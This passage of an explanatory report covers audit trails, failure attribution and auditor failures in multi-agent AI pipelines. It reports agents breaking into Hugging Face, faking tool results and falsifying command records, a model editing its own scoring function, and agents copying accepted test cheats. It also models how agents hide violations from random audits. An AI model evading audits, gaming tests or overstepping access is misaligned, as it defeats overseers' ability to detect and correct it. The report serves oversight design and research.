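Suppose the user's request is message 0, the researcher's figures are message 1 and the writer's draft is message 2. Someone changes $40 million to $42 million in message 1 to hide the researcher's mistake. The researcher's signature no longer matches the message, and the message's hash no longer matches the one stored in message 2. Replacing the hash in message 2 would invalidate the writer's signature. The person would need both agents' secret keys to change the figure without being detected.

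The full chain travels with the task, so each agent receives the user's signed request in its original words. A receiving agent can check either the latest signature alone or the whole chain. Both take negligible time compared with language model calls, so Laws and colleagues recommend checking the whole chain.

If the keys have stayed secret, the chain proves who signed each message, what order the messages came in, and that nobody has edited them since. It doesn't prove that the content is true, so the researcher's original message with the outdated $40 million figure would pass every cryptographic check.

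Laws and colleagues therefore have a language model read the chain for signs of bad work. When an agent had deliberately passed on a false intermediate result, this auditor named the right agent 83 percent of the time. It had an advantage over an ordinary auditor because it was told in its instructions that an attack had taken place.

Signatures also offer little protection if one party holds all the keys. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) discusses a company whose internal audit team relies on logs that an operator with access to the machine could rewrite. An operator who also held the keys could recompute the hash chain and re-sign every message. To guard against this, the company could regularly send the latest hash to an outside party. Each hash depends on all the earlier records, so any later change to them would produce a mismatch with the outside copy.

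Someone must also check the signatures on messages. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) gives an example from METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident, in which agents from OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agents shared a message board, and one of them accidentally posted under another's name. In response, 19 agents published public keys and sent 429 signed messages that day. METR found that one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A harness can prevent this by checking every signature itself and rejecting messages that fail.

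### Audit agents that read receipts

Some designs have auditors read the trail while the work is going on. In Gupta (2025), *Verifiability-First Agents*, each task starts with a structured file that sets out the worker's goals, limits and forbidden actions. Every tool call then produces a receipt that consists of an identifier, the tool's name, a hash of the input, a hash of the result, the time and a signature.

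Small audit agents, separate from the worker, read the receipts as they arrive. They combine fixed rules, a statistical classifier and a comparison of the worker's explanations with its goals. If their combined score falls below a set level, the system can ask the worker to justify its action, block its tools or pause it.

The receipts are short and reveal little because they contain hashes instead of the data. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a file stored elsewhere is the one the worker used, but not to check whether a revenue figure is right, so the system still has to keep the file.

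Gupta tested the design in 150 episodes, using agents on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters:

| System | Time to detect a violation | Time to correct it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 35.4 seconds | 18.9 seconds | 15% |
| Simple log monitoring | 21.8 seconds | 11.3 seconds | 12% |
| Gupta's full system | 11.9 seconds | 9.2 seconds | 9% |

Removing the receipts slowed detection by 13.4 seconds, which made the system slower than simple log monitoring. Removing the audit agents slowed it by 9.8 seconds, which left the system only slightly faster than log monitoring.

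These results are hard to rely on because Gupta's text and tables disagree. The text gives a 12.4 percent reduction in detection time compared with log monitoring, but the figures in the table work out to 45 percent. The text also gives a correction time of about six seconds and a false-alarm rate below 7 percent, both lower than in the table. Gupta measures traceability as the share of episodes in which signed receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction of events. Surprisingly, the system with no verifier scored 62 percent, compared with 85 percent for the full system. Gupta also doesn't describe the violations in the episodes, so the work is more useful as a design than as evidence that the design works.

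### More audits, better-hidden violations

The value of a trail also depends on whether the agents can alter it. Gans and Holden (2026) study this with an economic model in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*. An agent chooses between an authorised action and a more rewarding unauthorised one. If it takes the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much effort to put into hiding the evidence. The developer audits at random and sets the penalty, which is part of the agent's objective.

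More frequent audits deter some violations, but they also give agents that still break the rules more reason to hide it, so the developer may catch a smaller share of the violations that remain. For example, if the developer audits 20 percent of runs and an audit exposes a violation 80 percent of the time, it catches 16 percent of violations. If it audits 40 percent of runs but agents hide violations well enough that an audit exposes them only 30 percent of the time, it catches 12 percent. A developer looking only at the number of violations caught could mistake the drop for better behaviour.

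Rare audits can still deter every violation in the model. For a given way of hiding the evidence, the share of runs that the developer must audit is

required audit rate = net gain from the violation / (chance that an audit finds the evidence × penalty)

The developer has to audit at the highest rate that any available method of concealment requires. Suppose a violation gains an agent 10 points after accounting for the effort of hiding it, and an audit would find the evidence half the time. The developer must then audit 20 percent of runs if the penalty is 100 points, but only 2 percent if it is 1,000 points. If the agent can erase the evidence with little effort, audits will never find it, and no penalty or audit rate is sufficient.

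Rare audits can deter the agent only if it also can't find out in advance which runs the developer will audit. If it can find out by spending resources, deterrence requires a minimum audit rate that larger penalties don't reduce.

Gans and Holden apply the model to the Hugging Face incident. Some of the agents developed ways to falsify a record of their computer commands, but the evidence of the main violation survived. Gans and Holden conclude that the weaknesses were in the penalty and the grader rather than the record. The agents expected at most to lose credit for the task, and the developer had fixed the grader in advance, so the agents could benefit from learning how it worked.

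*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which an agent loses its reward if a monitor catches it cheating. Hiding pays when

chance of detection if open − chance of detection if hidden > cost of hiding

with the cost measured as a share of the reward. If hiding lowers the chance of detection from 60 to 20 percent and costs a tenth of the reward, the agent does better by hiding. Removing the reward for cheating works better in this model than penalising detected cheating, because a hidden cheat then gains nothing even if nobody finds it.

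These results are theoretical predictions, not measurements of how much deployed agents hide. They still give developers good reason to store the trail where the agents have no permission to edit or delete it. The harness can send each record to a separate system that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

### Common formats

Developers can record all this using PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. It describes where data came from in terms of entities, activities and agents. In the retailer example, the accounts and the revenue file are entities, and extracting the figures is an activity. An agent in PROV is anyone or anything responsible for an activity, so the term covers both the researcher agent and the firm that runs it. PROV has standard relations for stating that the activity used the accounts, that it generated the revenue file, and that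 version 2 is a revision of version 1.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, is better suited to recording a run as it happens. It represents a run as a trace made up of spans, where each span is one operation with a start time, an end time and usually a link to the operation that triggered it. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to details such as the model, the agent, the tool calls and the number of tokens.

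A developer who adopts OpenTelemetry needs to check two settings. The first is whether traces include the full text of prompts and answers. This is optional because the text can be long and sensitive, but without it a trace may show that the researcher called a model but not which figure the model returned. The second is how many traces the monitoring system keeps. Many systems keep only a sample to save storage, which is fine for measuring speed, but a client may ask about a report whose trace the system discarded.

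Neither OpenTelemetry nor PROV defines what counts as approval, so the developer still has to add the rule, the verdict, the reason for the verdict and the link from a rejection to its resolution. OpenTelemetry can record each operation while PROV connects the finished report to its sources, as long as both use the same task and file identifiers.

Many agent systems may not record enough to fill in either format. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that publicly available agent software is poorly equipped for audits, but its evidence is indirect. It uses a security scan of six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, and reasons that software that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

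### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, as published in 2024, will soon require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risks and monitor the system after it enters use. Providers, which develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, which use it, must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless another law sets a different period.

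The Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act doesn't prescribe a record for handoffs between agents.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament adopted amendments to the Act in June 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises them as mostly a way to buy time. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, by 16 months to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Other high-risk systems, such as AI in products that EU safety law already covers, have until August 2028. The European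 Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

A pipeline that writes reports on retailers would probably not count as high-risk, but it would if the firm adapted it to rank job applicants. The firm may also have to keep records for longer under financial or employment law.

### How much to keep

A complete record of agents' work can be too large for anyone to read. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. It had to delegate much of the reading to other AI agents. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that these agents may have made errors the team did not catch. One of the models used, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

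*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a person may understand every agent's log and still be unable to work out how the system reached a decision, because no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. A shared task number and a link from each handoff to the previous one make the decision easier to trace. The research institute Data & Society (2026) recommends making it easier for users to connect a final output to the agents' work behind it, and choosing what to show them according to the task and the user.

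The trail can therefore have two layers. A short record of each handoff, like the sample above, would let a person follow the report from request to delivery. That record would link to the full messages, source files and tool results for anyone who needs to investigate. The developer could keep the short records for years and delete most of the linked material sooner, after any legal minimum has passed. Material connected to a rejection or a complaint is worth keeping longer because it helps measure how many errors the auditors catch. Guan and colleagues leave the question of long-term storage open for EnviSmart, whose trail grows with the length of each workflow.

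Privacy is another reason not to copy everything into the audit trail. In a pipeline that ranks job applicants, each agent's input might contain an applicant's full CV. The developer can store one copy with restricted access and put only its hash and location in the handoff records. If the firm later has to delete the CV, an auditor can still verify the chain of hashes but can no longer check what the agents read.

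Hashes don't always hide personal data, however. There are only about 36,500 possible birth dates in a century, so anyone with the hash of a birth date can hash them all and find the match. Adding a long secret random value to the date before hashing prevents this.

A developer can test whether the trail is readable by picking a figure from an old report and asking a colleague who didn't work on the report to find the figure's source, the agent that supplied it and the rule under which an auditor approved it. If the colleague needs help from the people who built the pipeline, the trail is incomplete or too hard to follow.

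## Can the record show which agent went wrong?

A complete audit trail shows what every agent did, but someone still has to work out which action caused the failure. This task, called failure attribution, means finding the step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed, and the agent that took it. A step is one agent's turn, such as a message or a tool call.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define this with a thought experiment. Take a failed run, replace one mistaken action with a correct one, and let the later steps follow from the correction. If the run would then succeed, the mistake was decisive. When several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one counts:

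decisive step = earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success

### Where the error shows and where it entered

If the retailer report reaches the client with the wrong growth rate of 15 percent, someone who reads the log backwards from the complaint will find the auditor's approval first, then the writer's sentence, then the researcher's file with the outdated $40 million. The wrong rate appears in the writer's sentence, but the mistake entered with the researcher's file, two steps before the approval.

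Correcting any of the three steps would have fixed the report. *SIRCA* (2026), which presents a method for finding root causes, points out that a step's effect on the final outcome can't show whether the error started there or was passed on from an earlier step. The definition resolves this by choosing the earliest step, which is the researcher's.

This choice makes auditors look better than they are. An auditor acts after the worker, so if it misses the worker's error, the decisive step is still the worker's. An auditor's step is usually decisive only when a false alarm ruins correct work. A developer who counts only decisive steps could therefore find no fault with an auditor that approves everything, so misses need a separate count. The definition also identifies no decisive step when a report contains two unrelated errors and correcting either one alone would still leave the report wrong.

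Even in a single agent's log, the first visible mistake can come after the step that made the run likely to fail. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes restarting coding agents from each step of their failed runs and measuring how often they then succeeded. In its main example, a model reading the log identified the step with the first error message as the cause, but the chance of success had already fallen sharply at an earlier step, where the agent adopted a wrong idea.

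### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When collection to test whether models can do this work. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a team of agents for each question, produced 126 of the failures, and the hand-built Magentic-One team produced the other 58. Who&When also supplied most of the failed runs in Wang and colleagues' study of neglected evidence.

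Three experts labelled the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason for each failure, which took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first labels and settled these through discussion. Nobody confirmed the labels by correcting the decisive step and running the agents again. Some labels also attribute a crash in the harness to an agent, so a method that correctly identified the software as the cause would be scored as wrong.

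Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a model to find the decisive step:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names the agent and step.
- Step by step: the model reads from the beginning and stops at the first step it judges to be a mistake.
- Halving: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left. A log of 100 steps needs about seven decisions.

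At best, these three methods identified the agent at fault 53.5 percent of the time and the exact step 14.2 percent of the time, and some results were worse than random guessing.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores on the full benchmark in 2026. Its system first maps which steps used information from earlier ones. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what later steps did with it, and asks a model to choose the decisive step. In one run, a web agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent overlooked one of the films at step 16, and a wrong count appeared at step 19. The system correctly chose step 16 as the decisive step.

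Deng and colleagues also reran the three original methods with current models. With GLM-5.2, the model that gave DeFA its best results, they found:

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

Switching to a newer model therefore did little by itself to help find the exact step where the error occurred when the model read the whole log at once. DeFA's advantage nearly disappears if an answer within three steps of the correct one is good enough, as it may be for a person who will read that part of the log anyway.

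Accuracy in finding the exact step where the error occurred differs between the two kinds of run, which the combined figures don't show. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the two separately. Its method, running on the older GPT-4o, found the step in 50.0 percent of the CaptainAgent runs but only 32.8 percent of the Magentic-One runs, which can be as long as 130 steps.

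Naming the agent that went wrong is easier than naming the step, partly because there are few agents to choose from. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) counts an average of 3.6 agents in the CaptainAgent runs and 5.7 in the Magentic-One runs. In its tests, GPT-4o read each Magentic-One log all at once. It named the right agent in 59.8 percent of the logs but the right step in only 6.9 percent, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason.

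A simple program can sometimes locate an error as well as an AI judge can. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a program that looked for error messages, repetition and drift from the task found the exact step in 17.2 percent of the Magentic-One runs, the same share as a GPT-4o judge. On the CaptainAgent runs, the judge found it in 30.2 percent and the program in 12.7 percent.

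### Failures made to order

A collection of 184 failures is too small to train a model on, and experts are too slow to label thousands more. In *AEGIS*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) create failures whose cause they already know. They start with successful runs, using settings meant to make the agents repeat their behaviour exactly. A model then introduces an error into a chosen agent's work by altering what the agent reads or replacing its output. In a mathematical task, for example, it might insert a plausible but wrong calculation.

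Kong and colleagues introduced errors into runs and discarded those that still succeeded. They labelled each failed run with the agent and the kind of error they had introduced. This gave them 9,533 labelled failures from six multi-agent systems. Models trained on these failures became better at attribution, including on Who&When, where the errors occurred naturally. The labels don't identify the step where the error was introduced, though.

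According to *ReCast* (2026), a later collection called Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures made in a similar way, with labels for both the agent and the step. When Deng and colleagues tested 300 of these failures with GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact step in 80.3 percent. The all-at-once method found it in 69.7 percent, compared with 17.9 percent on the original benchmark. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves Who&When Pro's single-agent runs out of its tests because existing methods find nearly all the errors in them.

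An error deliberately added to a run probably stands out because the rest of the run was sound. A natural failure may contain several mistakes, some harmless and some caused by others. Synthetic failures are useful for training, but a high score on them is weak evidence that a method will find the cause of a real complaint.

### The first mistake in a long run

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied natural errors. They collected 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, operated computers or analysed biological data, and had people mark the first mistake in each. Two annotators worked independently, and their agreement on which step contained the mistake was 0.73 out of 1.

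The annotators counted a decision as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, which differs from the test in Who&When. If the retailer restated its 2024 revenue after the researcher copied the figure, the researcher made no mistake by Rahman and colleagues' standard, even though correcting the figure would have saved the report. Under their standard, a decision can also count as a mistake even if an agent later corrects it.

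After an agent's first mistake, only 30.5 percent of runs ended in success, and in 38.5 percent the agent never noticed the mistake. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. Invalid actions, such as malformed commands, were the most common mistakes, but most of them were consequences of earlier errors in reasoning or planning. A developer who only counted mistakes by type would therefore work on consequences instead of causes. A model sorted the mistakes into causes and consequences, and a second model agreed with it only moderately, so this sorting is less reliable than the human labels.

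Six leading models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then tried to find the first mistake. The highest accuracy was 26.8 percent on software repair and 32.3 percent on computer use, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, that did better than all six, including on scientific tasks it wasn't trained on.

Scout can also improve results when no one acts on its diagnosis. Rahman and colleagues had agents attempt each task several times and used Scout to pick the most promising attempt. The success rate rose from 81.8 to 90.2 percent on command-line tasks, but only from 75.6 to 78.0 percent on software repair.

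### What recorded handoffs add

It is much easier to tell which agent went wrong if the pipeline saves each agent's answer in a comparable form. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested this on 673 multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor that could see the planner's answer worked through the question, and a critic gave the final answer. Barrak ran eight arrangements of three models and compared every recorded answer with the correct one.

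A fixed rule then assigned the blame for each wrong final answer:

| Planner | Executor | Critic | Origin of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Wrong | Critic |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Critic |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Executor |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Planner |

The rule doesn't require a model to interpret a log, but it does require the correct answer, which a pipeline in real use doesn't have. It also assigns no blame to an executor or critic that leaves an error in place. Barrak concludes that most failures begin with the planner, but that result is partly due to the rule.

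The records also show how often each role repaired a wrong answer or spoiled a right one, as a share of all the questions it handled:

| Model | Executor repairs | Executor spoils | Critic repairs | Critic spoils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

These repair rates understate the skill of an agent that follows a strong planner, because that agent has few errors to repair. Barrak describes the rates as covering all the experiments, but they correspond to whole numbers of questions only for AGIEval, a set of exam questions. If each planner erred equally often in every arrangement, Claude as executor received about 160 wrong answers on that set and repaired 79, while GPT-4o received about 140 and repaired 12. About three quarters of the wrong answers GPT-4o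 received came from a GPT-4o planner, so its low rate fits the other evidence that models overlook their own errors. As a critic, Claude repaired 16 answers but made 10 correct answers wrong, which left almost no net benefit.

Barrak credits the structured handoffs with raising accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points over a simple pipeline. Checking can't explain most of that gain, because Claude answered 53.5 percent of the programming questions correctly when it worked alone but about 96 percent as a planner, before any other agent had seen its answer. Different instructions or answer formats probably explain most of it.

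### Rerunning the blamed step

Without a known answer for every step, the most direct way to check whether the blamed step caused the failure is to correct it and run the agents again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a finished log can't show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a test that returns the environment to its state just before the blamed step, substitutes a different action, lets the agent continue alone, and repeats this several times.

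A single successful rerun proves little, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. The developer needs a comparison:

effect of the correction = success rate with the step corrected − success rate from the same point without the correction

Suppose the retailer report is correct in 18 of 20 reruns with the corrected revenue figure. If the researcher finds the restated figure on its own in 6 of 20 reruns, the correction raises the success rate by 60 percentage points, from 30 to 90 percent.

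Restoring the earlier state is difficult because a saved copy can be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and ran a fixed program, rather than a model, from each copy. When the environment's tools failed at random 5 percent of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs departed from the original, and at 20 percent, 20 did. Runs restored from the same copy always matched each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The copies lacked the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Saving that position removed every discrepancy. The final results never differed in this experiment, so it is unclear how much such departures matter with a real agent.

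### 1,300 transcripts

Rerunning every suspicious step is impractical when hundreds of agents have acted on one another's messages for days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers one such case, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They used roughly $400,000 of model credits, or about $300 per transcript.

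The investigators first had to find out how much of the record was missing. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR sampled messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. The results suggested that the transcripts held only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI's own check put the share at roughly 30 percent. Anyone who relied on those transcripts alone could easily have named the wrong agent as the source of a plan. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. In a new sample of 100 messages, analysis agents traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author.

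The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which METR needed to work out which agent acted first. The team started from moments when an agent happened to see the real time and estimated the times in between. To test this method, they hid known times and estimated them from the known times on either side. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off.

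GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the reading. They searched all the transcripts in twelve sweeps, each for one kind of behaviour, and rated the passages they found. Other agents examined the top-rated passages and random samples. The researchers read a selection, but did not have time to read much of the analysis from some sweeps. An early sweep for deception missed tool results that agents had faked in over 7 percent of the transcripts.

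METR gives three warnings about relying on these agents. They made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent under review, which may have made METR's account too charitable. And they might have misled the team deliberately, although METR saw no case of this. About 5 percent of the agents under investigation ran on the same model as the agents reviewing them, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a shared base model is a concern here as well. METR believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no team could have read so much material in the time available.

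Even a complete transcript may not explain why a model behaved as it did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants in order to find the cause, including permission to run the models in similar situations, interviews with staff and, ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data.

### What an attribution can justify

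A developer can act on a doubtful attribution if the change is quick to make and easy to undo. Adding a check for restated figures to the researcher's instructions takes a few minutes, and a rerun will show whether it helps. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses to a system that writes reusable instructions for agents. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual feedback, even though DeFA gets the exact step wrong in about half of natural failures.

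Developers need better evidence to retrain a model, because retraining affects every later run and its side effects are harder to find. Random errors in the labels may partly cancel out over thousands of cases, but consistent errors won't. Suppose the researcher causes 60 of 100 failures and the writer causes 40. A method that identifies all of the writer's failures but also attributes 25 of the researcher's to the writer is right 75 percent of the time. But it attributes 65 failures to the writer in total, so the developer would retrain the writer first, even though the researcher causes more failures.

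The number of failures blamed on each agent should also be compared with how much work it did. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 85 percent of the successful attacks in a collection of safety tests arrived through replies from online services. But 85 percent of the tasks delivered their attacks that way, so the figure did not show a special weakness. Before retraining, a developer should rerun a representative sample of attributions to confirm them, and check whether one agent made most of the mistakes.

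Liability needs the most certainty. An agent can't pay damages, so a claim has to be against a person or company. Knowing that the researcher agent copied the old figure doesn't show who is responsible, because the investment firm may have written poor instructions, a supplier's search tool may have returned old accounts, or the model may have handled a clear instruction badly.

In many countries, a civil court decides whether a claim is more likely true than not. An attribution method that names the right agent 72 percent of the time may not meet that standard in a particular case, because the figure is an average over other systems' failures and is little guide to one disputed report. The parties would need records that nobody could have altered, evidence that the harness had not crashed, and repeated reruns with and without the correction. They would also need to establish what the agent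 could have known at the time. If the developer has withdrawn the model, the parties can't do the reruns, so they can use the record to show what each agent did but can't test what would have happened otherwise.

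## What happens when the auditor itself fails?

An auditor checks the work of several agents, so one fault in the auditor can let through mistakes by all of them. Engineers call a component a single point of failure if its failure alone makes the whole system fail. The auditor of the retailer report is one if nobody else examines the page before it reaches the client. Investigators still usually trace a failed run to a worker, because the worker's mistake came first.

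### How one fault can defeat a pipeline

An ordinary miss affects one report, but the faults in this table affect every report until somebody notices them:

| Fault | Effect on the investment firm's reports |
|---|---|
| The auditor stops, and the pipeline continues without it | Reports reach clients unchecked |
| The auditor stops, and the pipeline waits for it | No report reaches any client, however good it is |
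| The auditor approves by habit | Every report has an approval on record, whether it is right or wrong |
| The auditor checks against a wrong specification | It rejects the correct $42 million because its rules call for the original accounts |
| The writer can edit the auditor's tests | The writer changes the expected growth rate to match its draft |
| A coordinator gives every agent the same false brief | All the agents work on profit instead of revenue, and the auditor finds no discrepancy |

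Real systems have several of these weaknesses. Anthropic's Code Review lets a developer merge a change after a review crashes, and OpenAI's o3 edited the function that scored its own work.

An agent can habitually approve work because it was instructed to. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced 15 types of fault into multi-agent systems. One was an instruction to accept everything from a particular agent as true, which stopped the receiving agent from checking that agent's output. More advanced models were more vulnerable to corrupted instructions because they followed them more strictly.

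The false brief is a common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats several checks at once. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, recommends that whoever checks the results be able to reach every agent directly, not just the agent that delegated the work. In the retailer example, the client's correction would then reach the researcher and the auditor even if the coordinator misunderstood it.

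### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that a pipeline has *k* independent checks and that each misses a fault with probability *m*. The fault escapes all of them with probability *m*^*k*. Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a false brief, disables all the checks with probability *c*. Then

escape rate = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*^*k*

The first term covers the cases where the checks fail together. The second covers those where they all work normally and all happen to miss the fault. With *m* = 20 percent and *c* = 2 percent, the escape rates are:

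| Number of checks | No shared cause | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.03% |

Adding checks cannot bring the rate below 2 percent, but halving *c* to 1 percent would bring it to 1.8 percent with only three checks. After two or three checks, a developer gains more by looking for what the checks share than by adding another. They may share a brief, a source file, a model provider or the controller that reads their verdicts. If the auditors also tend to miss the same errors, the second term is larger than *m*^*k* suggests.

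Estimating *c* is hard because shared failures are rare. A developer who has seen none in 100 runs still can't rule out a rate of nearly 3 percent.

### A panel that could not approve

Adding auditors can also make it easier for all work to halt. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) presents a system built to search for a proof of an open problem in coding theory. Three auditors, running on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each finished proof, and the system accepted it only if all three approved. If an auditor crashed or returned a reply the software could not read, the system recorded a non-approval.

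Each rule is cautious, but together they made approval impossible in the 10 of 12 audits where the Claude auditor returned an error or an unreadable reply. The three runs, which took 186 hours and cost $5,694, finished normally, and the stored verdicts looked like ordinary rejections. The team suspects a problem in the software that reads the replies but has not confirmed it.

Under a unanimity rule, even a small failure rate can block a lot of sound work. If each of three auditors independently fails to return a verdict on 5 percent of outputs, the panel blocks about 14 percent of sound work for that reason alone. The remedy is to record "no verdict" separately from "rejected" and then either alert a person or call the auditor again.

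A single auditor would have been risky too. The Gemini auditor approved three proofs claiming to solve the open problem, all of which the GPT auditor rejected. The system would have announced a solution three times with Gemini as its only auditor and never with GPT, but the developers could not have known in advance which to choose. No expert judged the three proofs. Xu and colleagues note that they did not test repeated reviews by one model, which might have produced similar disagreements.

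Another safeguard was supposed to stop proof-writing agents from delegating work more than five levels deep. It held in the GPT run, but the Gemini run reached 108 levels, and again nothing in the output showed the failure.

### False lemmas

When an auditor accepts a wrong result, the error can spread to other agents that build on it. Liu describes this problem in Danus, a system whose agents share a collection of lemmas (intermediate results) that a verifier has accepted. If the verifier is weak, false lemmas pile up and ruin the run. Liu compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which useless traffic overwhelms a computer.

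Even a low error rate can make a long proof unreliable. If 2 percent of accepted lemmas are false and a proof depends on 50 accepted lemmas, the chance that at least one of the 50 is false is 64 percent, assuming the errors are independent.

Even rejected work can contaminate a shared library. Xu and colleagues' system extracted lemmas from the auditors' reviews as well as from the proofs, so 24 of the 93 lemmas it added came from critiques of rejected arguments. In one critique, an auditor pointed out that a calculation gave 4/9, not 5/8. The library stored this as a fact about the open problem, without noting that it came from a refutation.

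Of the 1,469 answers that the library returned to proof-writing agents, 174 cited at least one lemma from a critique. Nobody measured whether these lemmas did any damage. The other 69 lemmas also came from proofs that the panel had not approved. Xu and colleagues suggest labelling each lemma with its origin and, when the panel rejects a proof, marking everything derived from it as provisional.

### Agents that copy accepted cheating

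Wrong acceptances can also change how other agents behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write special code for particular tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An automatic check labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so only programs that cheated could get this label.

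When agents worked in teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' programs and the labels. The main results for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, come from several experiments:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
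| A cheat after review by an AI auditor, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The AI auditor approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 workers that then saw those cheats in the record cheated too. In other experiments, the record labelled a cheat as rejected from the start, and most agents still copied it. Rejecting a cheat therefore helps, but it doesn't undo the effect of showing it to other agents.

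Part of the explanation is that honest programs could not pass the faulty test, and the recorded cheat showed the other agents how to pass it. This makes cheating more attractive than it would be with correct tests, so the rates probably don't carry over to ordinary work. The rates also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

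Cheating carried over to new problems mainly within the same conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no cheat on the first. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 percent after an accepted cheat and 32 percent without one. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. However, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

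Objections worked best before the system accepted the cheat. After an honest teammate's warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when the record labelled it as accepted. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat from the record would stop the spread. If it would, a quarantine like EnviSmart's, which keeps unapproved files away from later agents, would be a simple protection.

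### Which arrangements survive a faulty agent?

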